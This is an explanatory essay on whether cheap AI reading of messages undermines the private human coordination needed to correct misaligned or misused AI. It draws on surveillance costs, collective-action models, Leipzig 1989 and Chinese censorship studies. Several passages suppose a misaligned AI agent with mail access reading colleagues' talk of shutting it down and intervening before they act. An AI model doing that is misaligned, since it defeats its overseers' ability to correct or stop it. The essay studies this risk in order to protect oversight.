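# Private human communication when AI can monitor it, and whether correcting AI depends on it

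## How a private conversation can be read, and what AI changes

Private communication is communication that only the people taking part can read or hear. Ordinary conversation has long been protected by the work it takes to listen, though nobody designed it that way. Someone has to open the letter or sit on the phone line, and then make sense of what they find. AI language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, now do much of that work quickly and cheaply. As a result, people who need to stop an AI system, or someone who is using one, may not be able to talk to each other unobserved.

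Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A system is misused when it does what its operator wants but the operator's aim is harmful, as when a minister has a model draw up lists of critics. Correction covers the remedies for either problem, including stopping, retraining or restricting the system, and removing the people who misuse it from control. Most of these remedies take more than one person. An engineer who notices a fault will usually have to persuade a colleague before she can persuade a board, and she will probably start with a message. People disagree about whether that message has to be private, but whether it can be is a more technical question that depends on where the message goes.

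### The path of one message

Suppose the engineer, Ana, types this message to a colleague, Ben: "The new model switched off its own logging. Can we talk before the launch meeting tonight?" Other people can read the message, or learn facts about it, in four places.

The message begins on Ana's phone and ends on Ben's, devices that engineers call the endpoints. The text has to be readable on both phones for Ana and Ben to read it, so anyone who controls either device can read it too. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) points to NSO Group, a spyware company that helps governments hack into people's phones. Management software on a work laptop, or an AI assistant with permission to see the screen, can give an employer much the same view. In client-side scanning, software on the user's own device checks content before encryption or after decryption. EU legislators have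 spent years arguing over using this method to find child abuse material.

Ana's message goes from her phone to the company that runs the messaging service. With ordinary email and most workplace chat, that company can read the messages. Google scanned Gmail messages for years to choose advertisements, and announced in 2017 that it would stop. Schneier guesses that the keyword data was too poor to be worth having. End-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages, because only the devices of the people talking hold the keys and the service passes along scrambled data. The company still has the metadata, the facts about a message other than its content, such as that Ana sent Ben a short message from the office at twenty to seven. Governments also usually go to the provider for lawful access, a legal power to obtain the content of communications, including encrypted ones. A provider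 without keys can't hand over readable content, so some governments want providers to change how their services work.

An AI feature can expose messages that encryption would otherwise keep private. If a messenger offers to summarise a chat, the text has to travel to wherever the model runs. Meta's Private Processing sends it to cloud computers that even Meta is not supposed to be able to see into. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the privacy advocate dkg thinks the basis for that promise is weak, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself, and argues that anyone who really wants AI in a chat should run it on their own device. Even then, dkg raises a valid concern. A summary on Ben's phone might leave out the part about the logging without either person in the chat knowing.

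A Wi-Fi router, an internet provider and cables connect the phones to the service. The people who run this network see encrypted data, so they cannot read Ana's sentence, but they can try traffic analysis, which means inferring who is talking, or about what, from the size and timing of that data. Trained classifiers have made this much more accurate. Phone companies also know roughly where each phone is. Schneier describes a search for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, were turned off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart. Ana and Ben might turn off their phones to be careful, and this search would detect their meeting because they did.

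A message can also be exposed once other people have its text. Ben may forward it, a court may order him to disclose it, or Ana may give up on her colleagues and post a warning on a forum under a false name. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the content of a message in transit but not the metadata, the endpoints or the way a person writes. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) lists studies in which language models matched pseudonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles, identified writers' native languages, and inferred the ages, incomes and locations of social media users. Researchers use the term "deanonymization" for linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account.

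### Who might be reading

A state has the widest reach. It can tap cables, serve orders on providers, plant spyware and buy records that companies already sell. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, which takes its title from such purchases, reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon reached deals with eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their systems on its classified networks. The deals give the Pentagon, which holds a great deal of data, access to capable models, but they aren't evidence that anyone there is reading private messages.

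An employer or a platform can monitor fewer people, but it often has better access to their conversations. It may own the laptop, the chat server and the office Wi-Fi, which are three of the four places where a conversation can be read. This is a particular problem for correcting AI, because the people best placed to notice a fault in a new model tend to work for the company building it.

Intruders, who might be criminals, rival firms or foreign intelligence services, have only what they can steal. The work of reading it used to limit the damage somewhat, because a thief with no staff could make little use of an archive of five million emails.

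The remaining observer is an AI system acting on its own, which reads messages in pursuit of a goal that no person gave it. It may not need to break in, because a company that uses an AI agent to answer mail and schedule meetings has already given that agent access to the mail and the calendar. Unlike a wiretap, a misaligned system might have a stake in what it reads if the conversation is about switching it off.

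### The price of reading

Schneier distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while a detective who spies on them reports what they said. The internet made surveillance cheap because phones, bank cards and websites routinely record people's movements and purchases, but spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) similarly argues that, until recently, governments and companies collected far more than they could interpret. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects that with AI such material "could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated".

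Keyword filters were a partial and poor substitute for human listeners. Schneier calls China's filtering of social media by word and phrase coarse and easy to bypass. Ana's message would pass most filters because it contains neither "leak" nor "whistleblower". A language model asked "which employees are worried about the new model?" can still find her, even months later if someone kept the messages. Schneier gives other examples of what an observer could learn from an archive. The observer could find out how a group is organised by searching for a person who gives similar instructions to several others, and then for the people to whom they relay them. The observer could also identify someone's confidants by looking at whom they tell secrets to. Together, these answers could give the observer a fairly good picture of a group of objectors before all its members had met.

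How much would it cost? AI companies charge by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises: a word, a number, even a punctuation mark. (In practice models often split longer words into several tokens.) Ana's message comes to 18 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one, so 20 is a fair figure for a short text. Take a million people who each send 100 such messages a day:

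1,000,000 people × 100 messages × 20 tokens = 2,000,000,000 tokens a day

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the company's page for a small model released in October 2026, lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At that price, two billion input tokens a day cost $200 a day, or about seven cents per person per year.

At three seconds a message, human readers would need about 83,000 hours to read 100 million messages, which is a day's work for more than 10,000 people. If they earned $10 an hour, their wages would come to over $800,000 a day.

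The answer depends on which model does the reading. OpenAI's *Pricing* and the price lists of the other two companies give a wide range:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | $0.05 | $100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | $0.10 | $200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.22 to $0.44 | $440 to $880 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | $2 | $4,000 |
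| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $20,000 |

Even the last row, at two cents per person per day, is a small expense for a state. OpenAI's prices for its small models also fell quickly in 2026. It launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to $0.20 at the end of July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, arrived in September at $0.10 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). That price was already available before September, as OpenAI still lists GPT-4.1 nano, a model from April 2025, at $0.10. The main change since April 2025 is that the same price now buys a more capable model.

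The $200 estimate is slightly too simple. Haiku 5.5's output costs $0.50 per million tokens, so having the model write a 100-token note on each person adds $50 a day. Longer reasoning before each answer would add more, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, reports that users cannot turn the reasoning off. He also found that the same long prompt uses about 1.25 times as many tokens as it did on the previous model. Anthropic, however, halves its prices for work sent in batches. Adjustments like these might double or triple the estimate, but it would still be below $1,000.

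### What the $200 does not buy

Text takes little storage. A day's two billion tokens, at roughly four characters each, fill about eight gigabytes, and a year's worth would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Speech costs more to process. OpenAI's cheapest listed transcription is $0.003 a minute, so transcribing ten minutes of talk a day from each of the million people would cost $30,000 a day, 150 times the price of reading their messages. Someone also has to record the speech first. Schneier notes that smart speakers are already always listening, though nobody is saving the conversations yet.

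The $200 pays for reading text that the observer already has, but getting the text is the hard part. If Ana and Ben use end-to-end encryption, an observer tapping the cable has no readable text to give the model. He has to break into their phones, or persuade or compel the provider to change its software. Now that reading is cheap, encryption is more valuable than it was when a shortage of listeners gave everyone some protection. But it doesn't protect email and workplace chat that a provider or an employer can already open.

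Errors are also missing from the cost. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of true items that the system flags. Suppose a company searches 1,000 messages, ten of which are about raising an alarm over a model. The system flags 20 messages, including eight of those ten. Its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Precision tends to fall sharply when the thing sought is rare. Suppose that 100 of the day's 100 million messages are about such an alarm, and that the system finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It wrongly flags about 100,000 messages, and fewer than one flag in a thousand is right. Low precision is an old and still serious objection to mass scanning, but AI weakens it. The observer can give each flagged message to a stronger model, along with 2,000 tokens of the surrounding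 conversation. Checking them all takes about 200 million tokens, or $2,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price, and would once have required a large staff of analysts.

A second reading helps only if the extra text settles the matter, and sometimes it doesn't. For a post on the forum LessWrong, *The frightening future i.e. present of AI surveillance*, the writer ran Anthropic's Claude on real, leaked search histories. Claude inferred an inner struggle from one person's searches for Catholic relics and saints and for gay male models. A commenter objected that this was a stereotype and that the person might be a pious gay Catholic. The objection seems right, and more searches of the same kind would not have answered it.

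How much these mistakes matter depends on who is reading. A prosecutor has to prove something in court, but an employer deciding whom to leave out of tonight's launch meeting can act on a weak hint and may never find out that it was wrong. Schneier also says, with little argument, that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. If he is right, even an inaccurate system could keep Ana from writing to Ben, because she can't tell how accurate it is.

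## The argument that correction needs unmonitored talk, and the objections

If Ana never writes to Ben, someone may still stop the launch. An auditor might notice the missing logs, or Ana might tell everyone at the meeting what she knows. The harm from her not writing to Ben depends on how many of the ways to stop a faulty system begin with a private conversation.

The strong claim is that every route to correcting AI needs unmonitored human communication, so correction is impossible without it. The weak claim is that some important routes need it, at least at the start. A single counterexample would refute the strong claim. The weak claim is harder to judge because it matters a good deal which routes those are.

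The argument behind both claims has four steps.

1. Correcting a powerful AI system, or removing the people who misuse it, usually takes several people acting together.
2. Each of them is at risk if too few of the others act.
3. Each therefore wants to know that enough others are willing before she commits herself, and she has to talk to them to find out.
4. A monitor with power over these people can read that talk and intervene before they act.

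Social scientists worked out the second and third steps long before anyone worried about AI. The fourth step introduces AI and requires a monitor who can act as well as read, for example by dismissing people, arresting them or warning the person they want to remove.

### Why people wait for one another

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices such as joining a riot or a strike, where taking part gets safer as more people do it. A person's threshold is the share of the group they must see join before they will join too. Teachers without tenure, for example, should have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because they have more to lose if only a few people walk out.

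Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. Now swap the person with threshold 1 for someone with threshold 2. One person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends there. The average threshold has gone from 49.5 to 49.51. In general, if F(x) is the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then

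r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

We can add a monitor to Granovetter's crowd, though he wasn't writing about surveillance. If the police remove the person with threshold 1 from the original 100, the riot stops at one person. If they remove the person with threshold 60 instead, it stops at 60. An early arrest keeps far more people from joining than a late one, so a monitor who can find the second or third person to join hardly needs to find the rest.

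Real groups are probably sturdier than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. Someone who would normally wait for two others will sometimes join after seeing one.

People in Granovetter's crowd can see who is already rioting. Before anyone acts openly, people lack that information, and those who want change may pretend that they don't. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the preference she declares in public. In his model, she weighs the rewards and punishments for her public stand against the discomfort of lying about her views. As long as the opposition looks weak, many people who dislike a government will publicly support it. A minor event that makes the opposition look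 slightly bigger can then lead a few of them to switch sides openly, which leads others to follow. Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

The Shah was no better informed, and in June 1978 he still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. A ruler who could infer private preferences from private messages would know how many people were ready to defect while each of them still felt nearly alone. This isn't wholly bad, since a government that learns how unpopular a policy is may drop it. But the ruler could then choose between conceding and striking first, a choice the Shah didn't have until it was too late.

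People who are willing to act together may still fail to, according to the political scientist Michael Chwe. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, imagines millions of people who would each join a march if a million others did. They may all stay at home because each expects the others to. To march, they need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about the march, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Chwe describes a study of a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. The soap opera had no significant effect on people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it changed attitudes when the village loudspeaker broadcast it or people heard it at community meetings. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports experiments in which participants chose between a certain profit from working alone and a larger one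 that depended on a partner also choosing to cooperate. More of them took the risk when they and their partner had common knowledge.

These findings are awkward for the case for privacy, because they favour public announcements over private messages. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism outlives its crises, goes further. It relies on a 1989 result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein that no finite chain of private confirmations can support a risky joint action. If Ana emails Ben a plan and emails sometimes go astray, Ben has to confirm that he got it, Ana has to confirm his confirmation, and whoever wrote last is never sure the message arrived. But the result depends on messages that can get lost. Six people meeting in a closed room can watch one another agree, so their agreement is common knowledge among them and hidden from everyone outside. The difficulty with such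 a meeting is deciding whom to invite.

### What AI adds to the fourth step

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes what a monitor could do at this stage. He writes that a powerful AI looking across billions of conversations could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". He thinks such a system might also list people who disagree with a government but have never said so. He ranks China's ruling party first among those who might misuse AI in this way, but he also includes democracies and AI companies, including his own. He calls domestic mass surveillance with AI a red line and would support new legislation against it, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

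Amodei's claim is a forecast about systems more powerful than those available when he wrote it. He mentions China's use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, but he gives no case in which an AI identified a group of opponents before it had formed. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) also write in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that predictive systems can identify dissenters and head off opposition before it mobilizes, but they take this claim from earlier literature. Their own study of six systems, from American number-plate cameras to a Chinese policing platform, is mainly about how officials and companies build and run them. There is better evidence about what a monitor would look for, since Chinese censors have tended to tolerate criticism more than posts that might lead people to act together.

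In their July 2026 essay *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Jon Penney describe a slower kind of correction. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana went from being immoral and illegal, to moral but illegal, to moral and legal. For that to happen, some people had to break the rules and let others see that no harm came of it. If AI surveillance discourages such experiments, they argue, "social progress becomes impossible". Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly suggest in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that many moral advances might never have happened if earlier rulers had had perfect surveillance, influence operations and automated enforcement.

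"Impossible" is too strong, since gay people and marijuana users carried on for decades while the police could arrest them. Schneier and Penney would answer that the old enforcement was patchy and that AI could make it nearly complete, which is reasonable but still a prediction. The chilling effect has better support. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, cite earlier research showing that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after news of American internet surveillance broke in June 2013.

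Daymude and colleagues also model how surveillance and punishment work together. Each person has a desired level of dissent, from 0 to 1, and a boldness, which is the weight she gives to acting as she wishes. Someone with a desired dissent of 0.5 and a boldness of 2 loses 1 unit by keeping quiet. With full surveillance and no tolerance for dissent, the authority can silence her with a fixed punishment of just over 1 unit. If it has no surveillance, and notices her only to the extent that her open dissent draws attention, the punishment has to be more than 2 units, so in this case full surveillance halves the punishment it has to threaten.

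In the model, a harsh enough policy can silence everyone in any population. But an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy step by step may never reach such a policy if enough people put up with punishment early on, because punishing them is a burden. The people in the model decide separately, so the model explains why someone might never speak up, but not what happens once people start to organize.

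In these passages, Amodei, Schneier and Penney write about people who use AI against other people. Amodei treats AI systems with dangerous goals as a separate risk. The argument applies to a misaligned AI only if the system can see the conversations about correcting it, recognizes them as a threat to its goals, and can do something about them. A minister who spies on his own officials meets all three conditions without special assumptions.

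### Six officials out of ten

Suppose ten officials run the system a minister uses to list his critics. If six or more refuse to continue, the lists stop. If fewer refuse, he replaces those who did.

Without any talk, their prospects are poor. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, models a similar case with ten people, at least three of whom must act to succeed. Each knows only how much she herself would sacrifice by acting, which may be anything from nothing up to the full value of success. The model has three equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody would gain by changing only her own behaviour. In one, each person acts with a probability of 28%, in another with a probability of under 4%, and in the third nobody acts. If six people are needed instead of three, solving Lohmann's equation leaves only the equilibrium in which nobody acts. Equilibria in which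 people sometimes act then exist only if success is worth more than about twice the largest sacrifice anyone could face.

Talk helps because an official takes a much smaller risk when she knows that five colleagues will join her. One organizer needs five conversations to recruit them. If the monitor detects each conversation independently with probability p, the chance that all five go unnoticed is (1 − p)^5. The organizer will need more than five conversations if some colleagues refuse, so the table also gives the figures for seven.

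| Chance of detecting each conversation | All five go unnoticed | All seven go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 87% |
| 20% | 33% | 21% |
| 50% | 3% | Under 1% |

These values of p are illustrative. The chance of getting through five conversations is already down to a half when p is about 13%. Sharing the conversations among the group doesn't help, because connecting six people takes at least five one-to-one conversations. Even with perfect encryption, p is never zero, because any colleague she approaches might report her.

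The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the minister's office has broken into the organizer's phone, and it has no other way to listen. Then it hears all five conversations or none, and her chance of going unnoticed is 80%, not 33%. But a monitor who can link conversations may learn more from five of them together than from each one separately. An official who has lunch in one week with five colleagues she doesn't usually see might attract attention, even though lunch with one of them would not. Since AI is good at linking records, (1 − p)^5 may well be too high an estimate of the organizer's chance of going unnoticed when the monitor uses AI.

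Detection also has to come in time. If the officials refuse tonight, an analyst reading their messages next week doesn't help the minister. Human staff often worked with such delays, which a language model can avoid.

The monitor may not be hostile. A security team that reads about the lists might pass the concern to an inspector, and detection would then help the officials. Suppose the organizer puts the chance of a hostile monitor at one in four. If the monitor detects half of all conversations, it has about a 3% chance of missing all of hers, so her chance of avoiding hostile detection is 75% plus a quarter of 3%, or about 76%. Who does the monitoring therefore matters at least as much as how well they do it. The possibility that the monitor isn't hostile helps her less if she can't tell in advance which kind she has.

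### Correction in public

The calculation leaves out anything the officials could do openly. One of them could take the lists to a court or a newspaper without asking any colleagues, and voters could then remove the minister. Elections, courts and the press regularly correct governments, and most of what they do is public by design.

Defenders of private communication can reply that each of these institutions involves some privacy. Clients talk to their lawyers in confidence, reporters protect their sources, and voters mark their ballots alone. This is true, but the strong claim still fails. A voter in a polling booth has privacy without communicating with anyone, and an official who is willing to lose her job can publish the lists under her own name. In Granovetter's terms, she has a threshold of 0. The examples do show that people rely on privacy in more places than it first seems, and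 that a country could protect a few of those places without making every conversation secret.

East Germany in 1989 is a harder test. The state controlled the courts, the press and the elections, and its secret police, the Stasi, closely watched the population. In June 1953 the state had crushed a revolt by half a million people. Mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years, according to Lohmann.

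In the early 1980s a small congregation began meeting every Monday at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was East Germany's ruling party) recounts that about 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989 with banners calling for an open country, and that Stasi agents moved in. From 25 September people demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. About 70,000 marched on 9 October and more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

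Hardly any of this was secret. *9 October in Leipzig* reports that the march that evening was widely discussed in the city. Schools and employers had warned people to stay away from the centre, and there were rumours of tanks and an order to shoot. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern argue that no group organized the gathering. Nobody needed to, because everyone knew the time and place and knew that everyone else did. Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), treats 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as a cascade that made hidden information public. Each turnout showed people at home how many others shared their view of the regime, and the Stasi could hardly prevent that by reading their letters.

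Churches sheltered the movement at its start, but they didn't give it an unmonitored place to talk, so their role doesn't support the strong claim. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* notes that people could at first voice their anger only on "relatively protected church premises". The authorities knew when and where the prayers took place, and people were safer there only because the state was more reluctant to use force in a church than in the street.

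The state's restraint on 9 October matters more. Chronik der Wende gives some of the credit to the party leadership, which could have sent in the army. The government already knew about the march, so better surveillance would have added little that evening. It might have mattered in early September, when a system that identified most of the 1,200 people at the church and their friends would have given the Stasi a short list to work through. Amodei also worries that automated forces could replace the people today's autocracies depend on, who sometimes refuse orders. A government with such forces would have less reason to hold back.

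Leipzig still refutes the strong claim, because people under heavy surveillance brought down a government by meeting in public. It is much weaker evidence that others could count on doing the same, since it was one success after 36 years without any.

Social scientists also disagree about why people took to the streets, which bears on whether people need to know that others are willing to join them. Opp and his co-authors surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig at the end of 1990, and many said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Opp concludes that protesters overestimated their chances. If so, people sometimes act without the assurance that, according to the third step, they want. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew they had won, and might have answered differently after a defeat. Opp replies that surveys reveal more about the protesters' attitudes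 than a formal model with no data. He is right about the model, but the hindsight problem is serious, and the survey can't show how confident people were on the morning of 9 October.

### Plotters and the vulnerable world

Privacy would protect six officers planning a coup just as well as it protects the six officials, because (1 − p)^5 doesn't depend on what people are planning. The minister may also need private conversations to set up his lists, and an investigator may have to read them to stop him. Anyone who defends unmonitored talk has to accept that some harmful plans will go unnoticed because of it.

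However, reading conversations is least effective against people with the fewest accomplices. A lone attacker doesn't need to talk to anyone, so a monitor who only reads messages between plotters will never catch him. Monitoring most hinders plans that need many people, which include coups but also strikes, committee votes and most other ways of correcting those in power.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about the lone attacker. The hypothesis is that some possible technology would be extremely likely to devastate civilization unless the world changes how it governs itself. Suppose someone discovers how to destroy a city with glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. States would have to stop each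 of them while they were still preparing.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might take. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of the world's output. That is roughly two thousand times the seven cents a year it costs to have a small language model read a person's text messages, but the tag would also detect an attacker who never writes to anyone.

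Bostrom argues that mass surveillance may be necessary if the hypothesis is true, but he leaves the overall judgment open. In Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, he says that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also grants that better tools of social control "could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion".

Bostrom's argument and the weak claim could both be correct. If one person can easily destroy a city, leaving people unobserved may be fatal. But if the operator of the panopticon turns tyrannical, the people who would have to remove him are wearing its monitoring tags. In Bostrom's scheme, both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. That helps against a corrupt officer, but much less if the fault lies in the AI that interprets everyone's recordings. Which danger is greater depends on how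 likely each is, and neither side has good estimates.

A narrower system might avoid part of the conflict. Bostrom wants the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and software can recognize bomb-making without analyzing what officials think of their minister. But the microphones would pick up both, so the limit would be a rule about what the operator may search for. Enforcing that rule would require people to notice if the operator broke it and then organize to stop him.

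### Which routes need privacy early

The case for early privacy is strongest when people have to find allies before they act and the target of the correction can read their messages.

| Route to correction | Need for private talk at the start |
|---|---|
| An authorized person switches the system off | None |
| An automatic shutdown or audit, set up beforehand | None |
| Election | None for the vote itself, if the ballot is secret |
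| Protest at a known time and place | Useful, but Leipzig managed with little |
| Complaint to a court or regulator | Some, if the complainant fears retaliation |
| Press report | Usually, until publication, unless the source goes public |
| Strike or mass resignation | Usually, until enough people have committed |
| Vote to remove the person in charge | Yes, if that person can read members' messages and act before the vote |

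The weak claim holds for the last two rows, and to a lesser degree for complainants and press sources. These routes matter because they are often the fastest open to people inside an organization, who tend to learn of a fault first. A board that wants to dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, can't use a public gathering to find out who supports the move. The routes that need no private talk depend on someone having granted the authority, installed the shutdown or kept the elections fair before the trouble began.

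Software could replace some of the conversations. Chwe describes Callisto, a sexual assault reporting system then in development. A survivor uploads evidence, and the system forwards it to the authorities only if another person uploads evidence about the same perpetrator. Neither has to approach the other or risk being the sole accuser. Officials could use something similar to register a refusal that takes effect only when five others have done the same. They would still need secrecy, because nobody would register with a system that the minister could read.

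An institution can also reduce the number of people who have to agree. If any two of the ten officials could suspend the lists, the organizer would need one successful conversation instead of five. With a 20% chance of detection per conversation, her chance of going unnoticed would rise from 33% to 80%. With a 50% chance, it would rise from 3% to 50%. But any two officials could also suspend a system that was working properly, by mistake or for bad reasons. Such a rule suits a short pause better than a permanent shutdown or a dismissal.

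## What monitoring has done to collective action in China

If a monitor can read people's conversations and break up a group before it acts, there should be signs of this in China. The Chinese government has monitored a very large population online for about two decades, and independent researchers have measured some of the results. They have mostly studied public posts, because outsiders can rarely see what happens to private messages.

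### What the censors removed

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Their software downloaded each post before a censor was likely to have read it, then checked repeatedly whether it was still online. They analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, usually within a day.

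The researchers then looked for bursts, when posts on a topic suddenly multiplied. They found 87 and sorted them by the event behind each one. An event had "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or a crowd, a person who had organized one before, or the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past. During bursts set off by such events, the share of posts that censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times on the same topic, while during bursts about government policy it was one point lower.

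Censors removed posts that attacked the government at about the same rate as posts that defended it. The rate was about 80% for posts about three of the collective action events, including Ai's arrest and protests in Inner Mongolia, and about 10% for posts about three policy topics, including the one-child policy. Censors took down a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's work on compensation for demolished homes, but left up one that accused Yulin officials of greed and of all keeping mistresses.

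Censors deleted nearly everything about an event that might lead to collective action, including posts that called for nothing. This is often summarized, too narrowly, as deleting calls to protest and sparing criticism. King and colleagues suggest that censors would find it hard to agree on whether a single post might stir people up, but can easily tell whether it is about a riot. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodized salt protected people from radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but censors removed many posts about it too, seemingly because they worried about people acting together without permission for any reason.

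The 2011 data included only published posts, so it missed any that sites had reviewed and blocked before publication. To address this, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) wrote their own posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013, all written by hand to resemble real ones. They randomly assigned each account either to support the government on a protest and criticize it on a policy, or to do the reverse. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government had no clear effect.

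The researchers also set up a Chinese social media site, closed to the public, so that a software company's support staff would explain censorship to them as customers. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies that internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 of them. The automatic filters held back 40% of the researchers' posts but were poor at picking out the ones about collective action. They even held back slightly more posts that favoured the government, apparently because people who praised its fight against corruption used the word "corruption". Human censors then corrected the mistakes. Effective censorship in 2013 therefore depended on tens of thousands of human readers, whose work a language model can now do cheaply.

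Later researchers have narrowed the finding about criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the 2011 posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for critical comments on its proposals. Officials had a reason to leave up criticism they had asked for, so those posts are weaker evidence that they tolerated uninvited criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky conclude that the thesis should be stated more conservatively. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action explanation with other studies, which argue that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. These are good reasons to doubt that criticism was safe, particularly as China tightened its controls after 2013, but they cast less doubt on the finding that posts about gatherings were unsafe.

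### Protests that spread anyway

Censors can delete posts about a protest without preventing the next one. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined 13.2 billion posts from Weibo, China's main microblogging service, and found millions that discussed protests. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same researchers tracked protests and strikes across Chinese cities from 2006 to 2017 to test whether such posts had spread unrest. Cities closely connected on Weibo are also connected in other ways, so the researchers measured how protests and strikes spread between those cities before Weibo existed and subtracted that earlier effect.

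Weibo still had a large effect on the spread of protests. After a protest in one city, Weibo raised the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days by about a third, relative to the average. By 2013 the largest waves of protest reached cities with roughly 15% of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 6% without Weibo.

In a random sample of 1,000 posts about protests, only two gave a time and place. In 1,000 posts about strikes, none called for action. Most posts described the cause, such as unpaid wages, and people's anger about it. People may learn from news of a protest elsewhere that acting has become safer for a while, which would lower the risk for those who were almost willing to act.

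Strikers still had to agree on a time and place. Staff at *China Labor Bulletin*, which follows labour disputes, told the researchers in 2018 that strikers typically did this through private text messages and used Weibo to attract public attention. This is the most direct support for the weak claim in these studies, but it comes from interviews with one organization. The messages were also private mainly in the sense that someone would have had to look for them, and the state could have read many of them.

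Censors removed 80% of the posts about some events, but much still got through. One reason is that the 80% figure comes from three unmistakable cases on blogs and forums. The share was lower on Weibo, where 27% of about 157,000 posts on sensitive topics were gone when Qin and colleagues went back to check in 2015. Another reason is that, by their estimate, about a third of the users who would have passed a post on had already done so by the time a censor deleted it. A model that reads every post as it arrives could remove that delay, but the government would then lose information it wants, because it learns about corrupt local officials from the same angry posts that spread protests.

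### Facial recognition and later unrest

Police can also watch who turns up at protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helped police control unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. They then compared unrest and contracts by prefecture, the level of local government below the province.

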